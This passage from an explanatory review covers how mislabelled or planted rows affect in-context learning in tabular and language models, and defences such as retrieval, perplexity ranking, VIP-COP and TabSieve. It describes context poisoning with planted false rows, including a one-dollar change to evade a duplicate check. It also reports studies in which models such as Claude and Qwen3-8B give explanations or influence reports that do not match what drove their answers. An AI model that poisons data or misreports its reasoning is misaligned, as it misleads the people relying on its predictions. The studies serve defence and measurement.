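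Using the full context also saves computation when there are many queries. TabPFN-3 can process the labelled rows once and store the result, which takes 7 GiB per ensemble member for a million rows, according to Prior Labs. Each new query then takes a few milliseconds at most on a high-end graphics card. Retrieval requires processing a new context for every query or group of queries. However, *Tabular Foundation Models for Credit Risk Prediction* (2026) points out that with retrieval, the computation for attention does not depend directly on the size of the table. When TabPFN-3.5 reads every row, the computation grows with the square of the number of rows once the table exceeds 128,000 rows.

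For the largest tables, some selection is unavoidable. In Ning and colleagues' set-up, a graphics card with 80 GB of memory could handle 4 million rows but not 4.5 million. They searched larger pools in blocks of 2 million rows and combined the results. Compared with a full context of 4 million rows, retrieval from 10 million rows lowered the log loss on Higgs by 3.5% but took 3.9 times the computation. On a table of US traffic accidents, retrieval from 7.68 million rows lowered it by 5.2% and took 2.1 times the computation. LightGBM, a boosted-tree method that trained on about the same number of rows, did slightly worse than retrieval on Higgs but better on the accidents table.

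Discarding too many rows reversed the gain on Higgs. Ning and colleagues first capped each group's retrieved rows at the 4 million with the most attention. The log loss then rose from 0.463 with a pool of 6 million rows to 0.485 with 10 million. When they instead split the groups that exceeded the cap and kept all the retrieved rows, the log loss with the 10 million pool was 0.456. The split also changed which queries shared a context, so the lost rows may not account for the whole difference.

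### When the nearest rows are wrong

Retrieval protects a prediction only when the nearest rows are more reliable than the rest. The earlier dilution example can show both cases. Suppose five rows close to the query have an attention score of 3, and 1,000 distractor rows have a score of 0. Retrieval keeps the five close rows and 28 of the distractor rows, with the same mix of labels as before.

| Close rows with the correct label | Distractor rows with that label | Correct label's share, all rows | Correct label's share, after retrieval |
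|---|---|---|---|
| 4 of 5 | 40% | 44% | 71% |
| 1 of 5 | 60% | 56% | 29% |

In the first case, retrieval corrects the prediction even though one of the close rows is mislabelled. That row's share of the vote rises from 2% to 16%, but the shares of the four correct neighbours rise by the same factor. In the second case, retrieval makes a correct prediction wrong because it discards the distractor rows that had been outvoting four wrong neighbours.

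If label errors are scattered at random, a moderate k usually avoids the second case. With 20% of labels wrong, the nearest row is mislabelled for one query in five, but most of the nearest 25 rows are mislabelled for fewer than one query in 1,000. Thomas and colleagues' results for retrieval alone levelled off at 100 neighbours, which would be safer still.

Clustered errors are more dangerous than scattered ones. If the clerk who misread a batch of loan files handled most of the customers similar to the applicant, retrieval will fill the context with that clerk's mistakes and leave out the correctly labelled files that could have shown the general link between debt and default. Retrieving more rows (a larger k) helps only if k is large enough to include files outside the affected group.

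Retrieval guided by attention could add another risk. In TabPFN-3.5, a mislabelled copy of the query row also increased the weight of genuine rows with the same wrong label. If TabPFN-3 behaves the same way, a mislabelled neighbour could influence which other rows the method retrieves, and the model's second run would then use a context already biased towards the wrong label.

Similar rows can also be a poor guide even when every label is correct. Yang and colleagues gave tabular models data from networks, with one row per node. Choosing labelled nodes close to the query in the network tended to work best where linked nodes usually have the same label, but sampling for coverage worked better where their labels tend to differ. Their method uses held-out labelled data to choose between these options, and the same check could show when retrieval harms predictions in an ordinary table. The check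 is less reliable if the held-out labels contain the same errors as the context rows.

None of these tabular studies added wrong labels to the pool, so the risk from mislabelled neighbours is still an inference from how the models work. In the closest experiment, by Kang and colleagues, Llama 2's accuracy fell when many labels in the pool of retrieved demonstrations were wrong. That result doesn't show whether random demonstrations from the same pool would have done better or worse.

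## Trials of filtering, relabelling and scoring rows

Retrieval selects rows by similarity, so a wrong label doesn't keep a row out of the context. Other defences check the rows before they enter the context. Some drop or replace suspect rows, some correct the labels, and some measure how much each row improves predictions for cases with known answers.

### Wrong answers in text generation

Gao and colleagues, in *On the Noise Robustness of In-Context Learning for Text Generation*, compared random and retrieved demonstrations from the same noisy pool. Llama 2 7B had to write an answer instead of choosing a label. Two of the six datasets contained general questions, two tested reading comprehension and two asked for code. The researchers replaced 20%, 40% or 60% of the answers in the pool. Some replacements were irrelevant to the question, such as "Earth" where the right answer was "cells",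 and others were plausible mistakes written by ChatGPT, such as "tissues".

The table gives the average score over the six datasets. The last column adds a defence called local perplexity ranking.

| Wrong answers in the pool | Random demonstrations | Retrieved | Retrieved, with ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.9 | 42.6 | 42.2 |
| 20%, unrelated | 30.6 | 33.8 | 40.1 |
| 40%, unrelated | 22.4 | 25.1 | 34.7 |
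| 60%, unrelated | 14.4 | 15.4 | 26.9 |
| 20%, plausible | 33.7 | 39.5 | 40.7 |
| 40%, plausible | 31.2 | 35.3 | 38.2 |
| 60%, plausible | 27.3 | 30.1 | 34.2 |

Retrieval still beat random selection on average, but its lead fell from 6.7 points to 1.0 when 60% of the answers were unrelated. On one of the code datasets it did worse than random selection, scoring 10.0 against 14.1. Using eight demonstrations instead of two generally didn't help when the pool was noisy, and sometimes made the results worse.

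Gao and colleagues also tested classification with GPT-Neo, a 2.7-billion-parameter model. Wrong labels barely affected its accuracy when demonstrations were chosen at random but clearly lowered it when they were retrieved, probably because a model is more likely to copy the label of a demonstration that closely resembles the query. This difference may help explain why early studies with random demonstrations found so little damage.

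### Ranking by perplexity

Perplexity measures how surprising a text is to a language model. For a text of m tokens z₁, …, zₘ, it is

exp(−(1/m) Σᵢ ln p(zᵢ | z₁, …, zᵢ₋₁))

A perplexity of 10 means that the model is as uncertain, on average, as if it had to choose between ten equally likely tokens. Wrong answers tend to raise perplexity, but so do difficult questions. A hard mathematics problem with the right answer can have a higher perplexity than an everyday question with the wrong one. Local perplexity ranking therefore compares each demonstration only with similar ones:

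1. Choose demonstrations in the usual way, for example by retrieval.
2. For each one, find its four nearest neighbours in the pool.
3. Calculate the perplexity of all five, each with its recorded answer, and sort them from lowest to highest.
4. If the chosen demonstration is in the higher part of the list, replace it with its nearest neighbour from the lower part.

Suppose a demonstration has a perplexity of 12 and its neighbours have 8, 9, 11 and 15. It is only the fourth lowest of the five, so the method replaces it. A demonstration with a perplexity of 30 stays if its neighbours have 33, 35, 38 and 41, because it is the lowest of its group. The method also replaces many correct demonstrations, but the substitutes are similar to the originals, so the average score on the clean pool fell by only half a point.

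Ranking recovered about 70% of what retrieval had lost when 20% of the answers were unrelated, but only about 40% when 20% were plausible but wrong. Plausible mistakes are harder to detect because the model assigns them higher probability, and they are closer to the errors people and language models make when labelling data.

A simpler version picks the demonstrations with the lowest perplexity from 100 candidates, without comparing neighbours. It took about five times as long as the local version on the four question-answering and reading datasets. It scored lower on clean data, at 40.7 against 43.0, but higher with 60% unrelated answers, at 30.2 against 27.9. At that noise level, a demonstration's neighbours are often wrong too.

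The local method depends on most neighbours being right and on the model detecting surprising answers. When the share of unrelated answers in those four datasets rose from 60% to 90%, the gain for retrieved demonstrations fell from 10 points to 0.9. With 60% unrelated answers, the gain was 5.2 points for a model with 6.7 billion parameters but 0.5 for one with 1.3 billion. Clustered errors could make the method fail at a much lower overall noise level. For example, if one clerk misread every similar loan file, the substitutes would contain the same mistake.

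Liang, Ahn and colleagues (2025), in *Dual Debiasing for Noisy In-Context Learning for Text Generation*, address pools with a high proportion of noisy demonstrations. They argue that both the annotations and the model's existing knowledge of the subject bias perplexity. Their method generates artificial neighbours to correct the perplexity estimate and gives each demonstration a cleanliness score. They report results comparable to those from a fully clean pool.

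### Repairing labels with a second model

Kang and colleagues also tested repairs for the noisy demonstrations described earlier, a task they call "in-context learning with noisy labels". They randomly flipped some labels in the pool to another class, and assumed that the user also has a clean sample equal to 10% of the training set.

Four baselines came from research on training ordinary classifiers with noisy labels. Each uses BERT, a small language model, which the researchers trained as a classifier on the clean sample:

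- Correction overwrites every label with the classifier's choice.
- Weighting writes "high" or "low" confidence next to each label.
- Reordering puts doubtful demonstrations first, where they tend to have less influence.
- Selection drops demonstrations whose labels have a confidence below a threshold, such as 0.3.

Selection could do more harm than the label errors. On the paraphrase task, it cut GPT-Neo's accuracy from 70.3% to 44.6% when every label in the pool was correct. Kang and colleagues attribute this to the classifier, which labelled about 82% of the demonstrations correctly. Correction ignores the recorded labels, so its results are the same at any noise level, but they depend entirely on the classifier. On hateful tweets, Llama 2 reached 57.4% accuracy with corrected labels, compared with 71.4% with the original clean labels.

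Kang and colleagues' method, rectification, corrects the labels of all ten demonstrations together. They trained a version of GPT-2 to read the whole list and write out corrected labels, so it could use the other demonstrations as evidence for each label. With rectification, Llama 2's accuracy never fell below 70.6% on paraphrases, 49.4% on film reviews and 69.7% on tweets, even with half the labels in the pool wrong. Without it, the lowest accuracies were about 59%, 40% and 56%.

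However, repair sometimes made the labels less accurate. On the film reviews, which have five possible ratings, it lowered label accuracy from 90% to 67.3%. Llama 2's predictions still did not get worse, so label accuracy alone is a poor measure of whether a repair helps. The predictions may have held up because a trained model tends to make near misses, such as "good" for "great", whereas a random flip can turn "great" into "terrible".

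An easier defence would be to retrieve demonstrations only from the clean sample, which contained about 900 examples for the tweets. None of the compared methods did this, so the results don't show that repairing the noisy pool is worth the effort.

### Defences that keep the suspect rows

Newer work for language models often tries to reduce the influence of errors without identifying them. *Context Tuning for In-Context Optimization* (2025) uses the demonstrations for a short round of optimisation as well as for prompting. It did better than ordinary prompting and one other tuning method on two benchmarks with up to 75% of the answers wrong. One was MMLU, which has four options per question. If the wrong options are spread evenly, answers with 75% errors are no better than random, so its lead at that error rate can't come from learning the correct answers.

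*Context Parametrization with Compositional Adapters* (2025) compresses each demonstration separately and adds the results. The method's accuracy on MMLU stayed clearly above that of ordinary prompting when two or four of the 16 demonstrations had wrong labels. *Controlling the Risk of Corrupted Contexts for Language Models via Early-Exiting* (2025) bases its defence on stopping at an earlier layer, which Halawi and colleagues had found could help when labels were false.

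Another method, from *Rethinking Label Consistency of In-Context Learning* (Chen, Zhang and Chen, 2026), uses synthetic data to find similar demonstrations with consistent labels. It outperforms ordinary retrieval on several benchmarks. Selecting for consistency should help against scattered errors, but not against the same mistake repeated across many rows, because those labels also agree with one another.

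Showing a model its own mistakes is less promising. In *Corrective In-Context Learning*, Sanz-Guerrero and Von Der Wense put the model's wrong predictions into the prompt beside the right answers. They expected this to improve text classification, but it did not in their experiments.

### Valuing rows by their contribution

Testing whether adding a row to the context improves predictions is more direct than using perplexity or classifier confidence to measure whether the row looks wrong. Chang and Jia (2022), in *Data Curation Alone Can Stabilize In-context Learning*, scored rows this way with two methods. The first averages accuracy on a separate set of labelled examples over many random prompts that contain the row. The second fits a linear model to estimate how each row affects the output. Across five tasks and two language models, drawing prompts from the best-scoring rows raised average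 accuracy by 7.7% with the first method and 6.3% with the second. These rows did not have especially low perplexity, so a filter based on perplexity would have selected different ones.

*DemoShapley* (2024) scores each demonstration by its Shapley value, a measure from game theory. This is the average change in the result when the demonstration is added to a group of others, taken over all the groups it could join. The number of possible groups doubles with every additional row, so large tables require an approximation.

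Chen, Ding and Akoglu (2026), in *VIP-COP*, apply such an approximation to tabular foundation models. Their algorithm needs only the model's predictions, so it also works with models whose weights are not public. It can score columns as well as rows. For rows, it works as follows:

1. Give every row the same starting value.
2. Draw a batch of contexts of a fixed size, favouring rows with higher values.
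3. For each context, predict a set of validation rows with known labels and record the AUC.
4. Adjust the values so that the sum of the values in each context comes closer to its AUC.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 for a set number of rounds, then keep the rows with the largest positive values.

A toy version of the lender's table has three rows. Customer 1 had heavy debt and didn't repay, customer 3 had little debt and repaid, and the mislabelled row has heavy debt and a false "yes". Suppose each context holds two rows and the validation results are:

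| Context | Validation AUC |
|---|---|
| Customer 1 and customer 3 | 0.90 |
| Customer 1 and the mislabelled row | 0.60 |
| Customer 3 and the mislabelled row | 0.50 |

Each AUC should equal the sum of two values. Solving for the values gives 0.5 for customer 1, 0.4 for customer 3 and 0.1 for the mislabelled row. Keeping only the two rows with the highest values therefore removes the mislabelled one.

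The mislabelled row's value is positive even though the row does harm, because the values must add up to the context's AUC, which is 0.5 even when the context is no better than guessing. The values are useful for ranking rows, but a positive value doesn't prove that a row helps. If the lender kept every row with a positive value, the mislabelled row would stay.

In the next round, the algorithm draws row i, which has the value φᵢ, with probability

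exp(φᵢ/τ) / Σⱼ exp(φⱼ/τ)

The temperature τ controls how strongly VIP-COP favours rows with high values. At τ = 1, the three rows have probabilities of 39%, 35% and 26%. At τ = 1/8, they have 67%, 30% and 3%. A low temperature reduces the effort spent on poor rows, but it can lead to repeatedly choosing rows that scored well by chance in early rounds. VIP-COP therefore runs several temperatures in parallel and returns the context with the highest predicted AUC.

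Giving each row a single value is a simplification, because a row's effect depends on what else is in the context. In TabPFN-3.5, for example, a mislabelled copy changed the weight of other rows. VIP-COP can therefore estimate only a row's average effect over the contexts it draws.

### VIP-COP with corrupted rows

For the noise test, Chen and colleagues replaced half the rows of each table with artificial ones. They drew each feature separately from its column, or drew all of a row's features together from a bell-shaped distribution with the table's means and correlations. They drew the labels at random from the table's label frequencies, so the labels had no real link to the features.

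The tests used TabICLv2 on 24 datasets and measured balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies for each class. The paper's text reports that VIP-COP improved on five other ways of building a context by about 7.0% to 8.7%, but the averages in its detailed results are 8.5% to 10.2%. These are relative improvements, not percentage points. VIP-COP lost 6.6% compared with its own results on clean tables, while the other methods lost about 12% to 13%.

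VIP-COP's gain over using all the rows varied widely across the 24 datasets. The median gain was about 3.5 points, and on eight datasets it was about one point or less. On a sky survey, VIP-COP raised balanced accuracy from 73.7% to 97.1%. On a chess dataset, it reached 52.2%, compared with 48.7% for all the rows and 84.1% for all the rows of the clean table.

The comparison with five methods is also weaker than it seems. On the 16 smaller datasets, the whole table fitted into TabICLv2's context, so the five methods removed nothing and had identical scores. The test shows that VIP-COP is better than no filtering on these tables, but doesn't compare it with another filter or with dropping the same number of rows at random.

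The original TabPFN is a harder comparison because its context held only about 1,000 rows, so all but one method had to select rows. The strongest alternative divided the table into groups with a decision tree and gave each query the rows in its group. VIP-COP's average lead over it was 1.9% with one type of artificial row and 5.2% with the other, and neither difference was statistically significant. Using similar rows for each query protected predictions almost as well as scoring every row, at least against this type of noise.

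VIP-COP also improved TabICLv2's balanced accuracy by about 2% on clean tables, but it did worse than the full or near-full context on five of the 24. On electricity prices, it lowered balanced accuracy from 91.4% to 88.9%, presumably by removing useful rows.

### Planted outliers

A second test used real records as the bad rows. OutFormer, a tabular foundation model for outlier detection, reads a context of normal cases and scores how unusual each query is. Chen and colleagues took 83 datasets with 6,000 normal rows each and replaced some of those rows with real outliers, presented as normal. In each of 100 rounds, VIP-COP used 1,000 correctly labelled validation rows to score 2,000 contexts of 500 rows. It kept the best 3,000 rows.

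| Outliers in the pool | AUC, random context | AUC, selected context | Planted outliers removed | Outliers left in the selected context |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.705 | 0.765 | – | – |
| 5% | 0.579 | 0.752 | 67% | 3.3% |
| 20% | 0.525 | 0.690 | 59% | 16.4% |

Selection by VIP-COP clearly limited the damage but was imprecise. It dropped half of the 6,000 rows, including about 49% of the clean ones. When 20% of the rows were planted outliers, it removed 59% of them, which reduced their share of the context only to 16.4%.

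Removing outliers therefore can't account for the whole benefit. A selected context with 16.4% outliers had an AUC of 0.690, compared with 0.579 for a random context from a pool with 5% outliers. VIP-COP may have removed the most harmful outliers or found especially useful normal rows. It also learned from 1,000 labelled validation rows that random selection didn't use, which probably explains its lead on the clean pool.

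### What scoring costs

VIP-COP takes about four minutes for 100 rounds with TabICLv2, while an ordinary prediction needs a single pass through the model. Most runs reached their best context within 75 rounds, and the user can then reuse that context for every query. Keeping only the 5,000 top-ranked rows, instead of up to 48,000, lowered performance by only 1.8%. If the table changes every hour, the user has to keep rescoring the rows or rely on old scores.

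The more demanding requirement is a set of validation rows with reliable labels. The method can tolerate some random errors in these labels. If 20% of them flip at random and the classes are balanced, the three AUCs in the toy example shrink towards one half, to 0.74, 0.56 and 0.50. The values become 0.40, 0.34 and 0.16, so the order stays the same, but the smaller gaps are harder to measure. Systematic errors are worse, because if the clerk who misread the loan files also labelled the validation rows, contexts that repeat the clerk's mistakes will get higher scores and the algorithm will favour the false rows.

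When every query uses the same context, scoring rows by their average effect on validation data can also undervalue rows that matter to only a few queries. If rich applicants are rare in the validation data, the customer with an income of 310 will have little measured value. This scoring can overlook harmful rows too. Alparslan found that a mislabelled copy of one query row hardly changed the AUC on other rows, so an average would probably not reveal the harm.

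Chen and colleagues describe their artificial rows as a stress test rather than a model of realistic errors. A table in which half the records are random is an extreme case, and it contains no rows with genuine features but wrong labels. The planted outliers are more realistic, but only for a model whose context is supposed to contain normal cases.

### Checks at prediction time

A mislabelled copy does harm when the query it duplicates arrives, so Alparslan proposes checking the context before each prediction. The program raises an alarm if any context row matches the query exactly on every feature. This requires no model or threshold. It found every planted copy in the experiments, because each was an exact duplicate by design.

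Without an attack, the check raised an alarm for an average of 2% of queries. The rate was at or near zero on most of the 30 datasets, but 9% on spam, 19% on wine and 29% on mammography. Raising an alarm only when the duplicates have conflicting labels would reduce the number of alarms, but it would miss a lone false copy. Deleting all duplicates isn't a good response, since correctly labelled copies fixed most of the wrong predictions in the same study. Alparslan treats an alarm as a reason to look at the case.

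An attacker could avoid the check by changing the copied applicant's income by one dollar. Allowing for small differences would catch this but raise more false alarms, because it would also flag legitimate close neighbours, which are normally the best evidence. The check could also miss a row that is far from the query in the table but close to it in the model's internal vectors. It doesn't detect ordinary labelling mistakes on similar customers either, so it does little for general data quality.

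For this reason, Alparslan also recommends restricting who can write to the table and logging the context behind each prediction. These measures matter most when the model reads a live table. A loan officer could add a false row to get an applicant approved and then delete it, and without a log nobody could reconstruct why the model approved the applicant. An organisation can check the rows of a fixed context once before use, but any errors it misses will affect every later prediction.

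Other checks estimate whether a prediction is likely to be right instead of looking for particular rows. In *Easier to Judge than to Find*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) do this for language models. They first test training queries with random sets of demonstrations to measure how often each query succeeds. They use the results to train one small model to predict a query's difficulty and others to judge whether a given set of demonstrations will work for it. For a new query, the system draws random sets until a judge accepts one or the budget runs out. If it finds no suitable set, it marks the query as risky.

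This was up to 3.4% more accurate than strong learned selection methods and up to 23 times as fast, on five classification datasets with two models of 7 and 8 billion parameters. The judges learn from labelled trials, so false labels in those trials could teach them to accept bad demonstrations. For tabular models, *Topological Signatures of Context-Level Reliability in TabPFN* (2026) investigates whether the geometry of TabPFN's internal vectors can show when its predictions are reliable. Any such method would also have to detect confident errors, like those that mislabelled copies caused in TabPFN-3.5.

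## Trials of models that choose their own rows

Retrieval and filtering determine which rows go into the context. In explicit selection, every row stays in the context, and the model lists the ones it will rely on before it predicts. Wang and colleagues trained a language model, TabSieve, to do this.

### Pointing a model at the wrong rows

Before training TabSieve, Wang and colleagues tried a shortcut on Qwen3-8B, a general language model with 8 billion parameters. They inserted a line into the model's reasoning that listed the rows it would use by number. For the lender's applicant, the line might list customers 1 and 2. They used an embedding model to turn each row into a vector, then counted the rows most similar to the query row as evidence and the rest as distractors. LoCalPFN inspired this criterion.

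One trial compared predictions made with a line naming similar rows, a line naming dissimilar rows, and no such line, using 80 prediction tasks for each context size. Naming similar rows generally improved the predictions, and naming dissimilar ones made them worse than having no line. The gap usually widened as the line named more rows.

All three versions contained the same context, so the experiment measures the harm from misdirected emphasis, not from the presence of distractor rows. Reading about customers 3 and 4 among others is different from having already committed to them in reasoning. The samples were also small, at 80 tasks. An accuracy of 60% therefore has a standard error of about 5.5 points, although using the same tasks in every version makes the comparison somewhat more precise.

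The line that named similar rows also moved attention towards those rows and away from the others. Some shift is expected because the line repeats the row numbers just before the model predicts, and higher attention doesn't prove that a row determined the answer.

Language models may need this kind of help mainly on wide tables. When Garnelo and Czarnecki gave Claude Opus 4.6 tables with two features, its predictions agreed with a simple nearest-row rule at 91% of the points tested. On real tables with more columns, none of 252 conventional models, including nearest-row rules, agreed with Claude on more than 65% of predictions.

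### How TabSieve learns to select

Wang and colleagues built the training data from 331 real tables:

1. A larger "teacher" model judged which columns could serve as prediction targets, so one table could supply several tasks. The researchers removed identifier columns and kept the smallest set of features that held 90% of the total mutual information with the target, a measure of how much a feature reveals about it.
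2. They compared row embeddings with the target column left out. The 32 rows most similar to the query formed an evidence pool.
3. They drew contexts of 0, 4, 8, 16 or 32 rows from this pool and from the whole table. At most half of the rows were evidence rows, and the average share was 26%.
4. The teacher selected evidence rows, explained its reasoning and predicted the target, with up to five attempts. The researchers kept correct classifications and numerical predictions within 25% of the true value, then used another model to discard traces with faulty logic or leaked answers.

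This left 41,083 traces, on which they fine-tuned Qwen3-8B. The second stage was reinforcement learning, in which the model wrote eight responses to each task and training made the better ones more likely. Each response received three rewards:

- The format reward is 1 if the response contains a selection line and a properly marked answer, and 0 otherwise.
- The evidence reward is the F1 score between the rows the model named and the evidence rows in the context.
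- The correctness reward is 1 or 0 in classification. For a numerical target y and a prediction ŷ, it is exp(−|ŷ − y|/|y|), so an error of 10% earns 0.90.

Training then compares each reward with the same reward for the other responses in the group. This gives an advantage,

A = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

and the total is 0.1 times the format advantage, plus 0.2 times the evidence advantage, plus 0.7 times the correctness advantage.

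Suppose the evidence rows for the lender's applicant are customers 1 and 2, and a response names customers 1, 2 and 3. Precision is 2/3 and recall is 1, so F1 is 2 × (2/3 × 1) / (2/3 + 1) = 0.8. If the group's evidence rewards have a mean of 0.6 and a standard deviation of 0.2, the evidence advantage is 1. Suppose the response also correctly predicts "no", as do three of the other seven. Correctness then has a mean and a standard deviation of 0.5, so the correctness advantage is also 1. All eight responses have the right format, so the format advantage is zero. With weights of 0.2 for evidence and 0.7 for correctness, the total is 0.2 + 0.7 = 0.9. A response that named exactly customers 1 and 2 but predicted "yes" would have an evidence advantage of 2 and a correctness advantage of −1, for a total of 0.2 × 2 − 0.7 = −0.3.

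Correctness dominates in this example only because some predictions were right and others wrong. If all eight predictions are right, or all eight wrong, every correctness advantage is zero. Training then favours the responses that chose more similar rows, even if another response reached the right answer from less similar rows.

Wang and colleagues found that early in training, regression tasks had larger correctness advantages on average than classification tasks and dominated the updates. The same arithmetic probably explains this imbalance, since eight class labels are often all right or all wrong, whereas eight numerical predictions almost always differ. The researchers tracked the average size of the advantages for each task type as training went on. They then multiplied the regression advantages by the ratio of the classification average to the regression average, kept between 0.8 and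 1. If the averages were 0.6 for classification and 0.8 for regression, the ratio would be 0.75 and the multiplier would be 0.8. Without the lower limit, TabSieve's accuracy fell from 67.0% to 66.0%, and without the running average it fell to 65.1%.

### Results on 127 tables

The evaluation covered 75 classification and 52 regression tables, none of which appeared in TabSieve's training data. Contexts were random rows from the same table, drawn with three random seeds. The table gives the average classification accuracy.

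| Context rows | TabSieve | Qwen3-8B | Qwen2.5-72B | TabPFN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 54.6% | 48.2% | 54.1% | – |
| 4 | 65.8% | 58.8% | 63.7% | 52.7% |
| 8 | 69.3% | 60.9% | 68.0% | 60.7% |
| 16 | 71.0% | 63.0% | 69.0% | 69.2% |
| 32 | 74.33% | 65.67% | 70.9% | 73.67% |

TabSieve had the highest accuracy and the lowest regression error at every context size. With 32 rows, its regression error (NMAE) was 0.139, compared with 0.222 for Qwen3-8B and 0.144 for TabPFN. Over the five context sizes, TabSieve averaged 67.0% accuracy in classification, and Qwen2.5-72B, a model nine times as large, averaged 65.1%. The paper's headline classification gain of 2.92% is relative and matches this lead.

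TabSieve's lead over TabPFN shrank from 13 points with 4 context rows to 0.7 with 32. Each context size was tested on 5,000 query rows, so 0.7 points is about the size of the sampling error. The comparison cites the first TabPFN paper and includes no later tabular foundation model such as TabICLv2. TabPFN would probably overtake TabSieve with more context rows, where column names matter less.

Language models may also have seen public tables, labels included, in pretraining. Garnelo and Czarnecki tested for this by leaving every row of one class out of the context and asking Claude to label those rows. A model that learns only from the context should never predict the missing class. Claude recovered the original labels almost perfectly on two well-known datasets, iris and breast cancer, and to a large extent on two others. Memorised labels could inflate TabSieve's lead over TabPFN, but they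 are less likely to explain its lead over Qwen3-8B, which had the same pretraining.

Accuracy understates the improvement over Qwen3-8B on tables with a rare class. With four rows, macro-F1, the unweighted average of the F1 scores for each class, rose from 34.6 to 54.1, while accuracy rose by seven points. With so few rows, Qwen3-8B tended to predict the most common class for everything.

### How much comes from selection

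TabSieve scored 6.5 points higher than Qwen3-8B even without context rows, when there was nothing to select, so part of its advantage must come from better reasoning about column names and values. With 32 rows, it scored 8.7 points higher and made 25% fewer errors than Qwen3-8B, compared with 12% fewer without rows. Its training apparently improved its use of the context too, but we can't tell from these figures whether naming rows was the reason.

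An ablation gives more direct evidence. Wang and colleagues deleted the selection step from the teacher's traces, fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on the shortened traces, and then applied reinforcement learning without the evidence reward. The model did worse than TabSieve both after fine-tuning and after reinforcement learning. Keeping the selection step but dropping the evidence reward also lowered performance. However, the shortened traces may have been harder to learn from because the later reasoning relied on the deleted step. A control trained on traces that select random rows would test how much of the benefit comes from the choice of rows rather than from having a complete trace.

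Prompting models to select rows without training them to do so raised accuracy only slightly. A prompt to identify and list similar rows raised Qwen3-8B's average accuracy from 59.31% to 59.79%, closing about 6% of the gap to TabSieve. The same prompt raised Qwen2.5-72B's accuracy from 65.1% to 65.9%.

The study lacks a simple retrieval baseline, in which the embedding model that supplied the training labels picks the most similar rows at test time and Qwen3-8B predicts from those rows alone. If this worked as well as TabSieve, the model wouldn't need to learn to select rows.

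### Removing the selected rows

To check whether the selected rows were useful, Wang and colleagues deleted them from the context and gave the rest to Qwen3-8B. Its average accuracy fell from 59.31% to 43.57%, and its NMAE rose from 0.258 to 0.336.

These averages include the setting with no context rows, where there is nothing to delete and accuracy stays at 48.18%. The average over the other four settings is not in the paper, but it follows from the published figures:

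(5 × 43.57 − 48.18) / 4 = 42.4

The same calculation for the other averages gives:

| Context for Qwen3-8B | Accuracy | NMAE |
|---|---|---|
| No rows | 48.2% | 0.325 |
| 4 to 32 rows, complete | 62.1% | 0.241 |
| 4 to 32 rows, selected rows deleted | 42.4% | 0.339 |

After the deletion, Qwen3-8B scored below the 48.2% it reaches with no context, so losing useful rows can't by itself explain the drop. A smaller context doesn't explain much of it either, because halving the number of rows, from 32 to 16, 16 to 8 or 8 to 4, lowered the score by only two to three points each time. The remaining rows must have misled the model.

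Class skew is a likely reason. Suppose the context has four customers who repaid and four who defaulted, and the applicant will default. If TabSieve selects three of the defaulters, deleting those rows leaves four customers who repaid and one who defaulted. A model that leans towards the most common class, as Qwen3-8B does with few rows, will then wrongly predict that the applicant will repay. In regression, deleting the rows with targets close to the query's would likewise skew the remaining values.

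The drop would then occur even if the three selected rows were no more informative than the remaining defaulter. It would also occur if TabSieve predicted the answer first and then listed rows that matched it. Wang and colleagues didn't delete random rows for comparison. The best control would delete the same number of random rows, with the same labels as the selected ones. Ning and colleagues used similar controls to examine the failure of attention-guided retrieval.

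### Similarity as the training target

The evidence reward trains TabSieve to find similar rows, which are not always the rows that improve a prediction. Wang and colleagues compared the similarity labels with labels based on influence. For the influence labels, they removed one context row at a time, ran Qwen3-8B five times without it, and marked as evidence the rows whose removal lowered the model's performance most.

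Between 77% and 84% of the influential rows also counted as evidence by similarity, but only 62% to 66% of the similar rows were influential. A model trained on the influence labels did about as well as TabSieve, with 70.7% accuracy against 71.0% at 16 rows, and neither was consistently better.

The influence labels are imprecise because, with only five runs, one changed answer moves the measured accuracy by 20 points. Removing one row at a time can also miss the influence of rows that support the same answer. Customers 1 and 2 both support "no", so removing either one may change nothing. The labels also take much more compute than similarity, which needs only the embeddings. With a context of 32 rows, labeling a single training example takes 165 runs of the model.

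Similarity labels and influence labels should differ most on a mislabelled row. Similarity ignores the target column, so similarity labels count the lender's mislabelled row as evidence for the applicant. A response that names only customers 1 and 2 then has an F1 of 0.8, and one that also names the mislabelled row has an F1 of 1. Influence labels would usually exclude that row, because removing it improves predictions. The correctness reward could teach TabSieve to avoid such rows, but only if its training tables contained enough recognisable examples.

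Wang and colleagues added no label errors or corrupted values in their tests, so the results cover only distractor rows. TabSieve outputs a single label without probabilities, so its log loss is unknown. The study tested TabSieve at only one size, 8 billion parameters.

### Whether the named rows are the ones used

Wang and colleagues argue that the selection line lets people audit how the model uses the context. If a lender's model lists customers 1 and 2, a loan officer can look up their records, but this is useful only if the prediction depended on those records.

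One of the paper's examples raises doubts about whether TabSieve relies only on the rows it selects. The task is to predict whether a student will go to college, using the records of four others. TabSieve selects two similar students, one who will go and one who won't, and correctly predicts that the student in question won't. But its reasoning then cites a third student, who isn't in the selection line, to argue that gender matters little. The removal test can't resolve this doubt, because it measured how much Qwen3-8B needed the selected rows, not whether TabSieve had used them.

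The training traces are another reason for caution. When the teacher's numerical prediction was within 25% of the true value, the researchers had it revise its reasoning until the final value matched exactly. The revised reasoning justifies a known answer, and may differ from the reasoning a model would use to find it.

Garnelo and Czarnecki also found that Claude can give a plausible but wrong explanation for correct predictions. They asked it to label points in 20 two-feature tasks and to state the rule it was using. In ten tasks, the predictions largely matched the true pattern, but in four of those the stated rule did not. In the other ten, neither the predictions nor the rule matched it.

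*Did the Model Use That?* (Zhou, Sang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models can report what influenced their answers. The researchers gave models questions with a suggested answer and asked for a final line naming any supplied information the answer relied on. They counted a suggestion as influential if the model gave the suggested answer after seeing it, but gave that answer in at most one of four attempts without it. They scored the reports by balanced accuracy, which is 0.5 for guessing.

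Qwen3-8B, the base model for TabSieve, scored 0.49 and left out nearly every suggestion that had influenced its answers. Eleven leading models scored between 0.50 and 0.66. Telling Qwen3-8B to name only information that had changed its answer raised its score to just 0.51. When Zhou and colleagues trained it to acknowledge influential suggestions in its reasoning, the reasoning scored 0.74 but the final line stayed at 0.50. Training it directly on the final line, with labels based on its answers with and without the suggestion, raised that line's score to 0.86.

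TabSieve had no such training, because its evidence reward depends on similarity, not on whether a named row changed the prediction. A model that learns to report one kind of influence may not be able to report the influence of table rows. When Zhou and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B only on user suggestions, its score for reporting the influence of tool outputs fell from 0.72 to 0.53.

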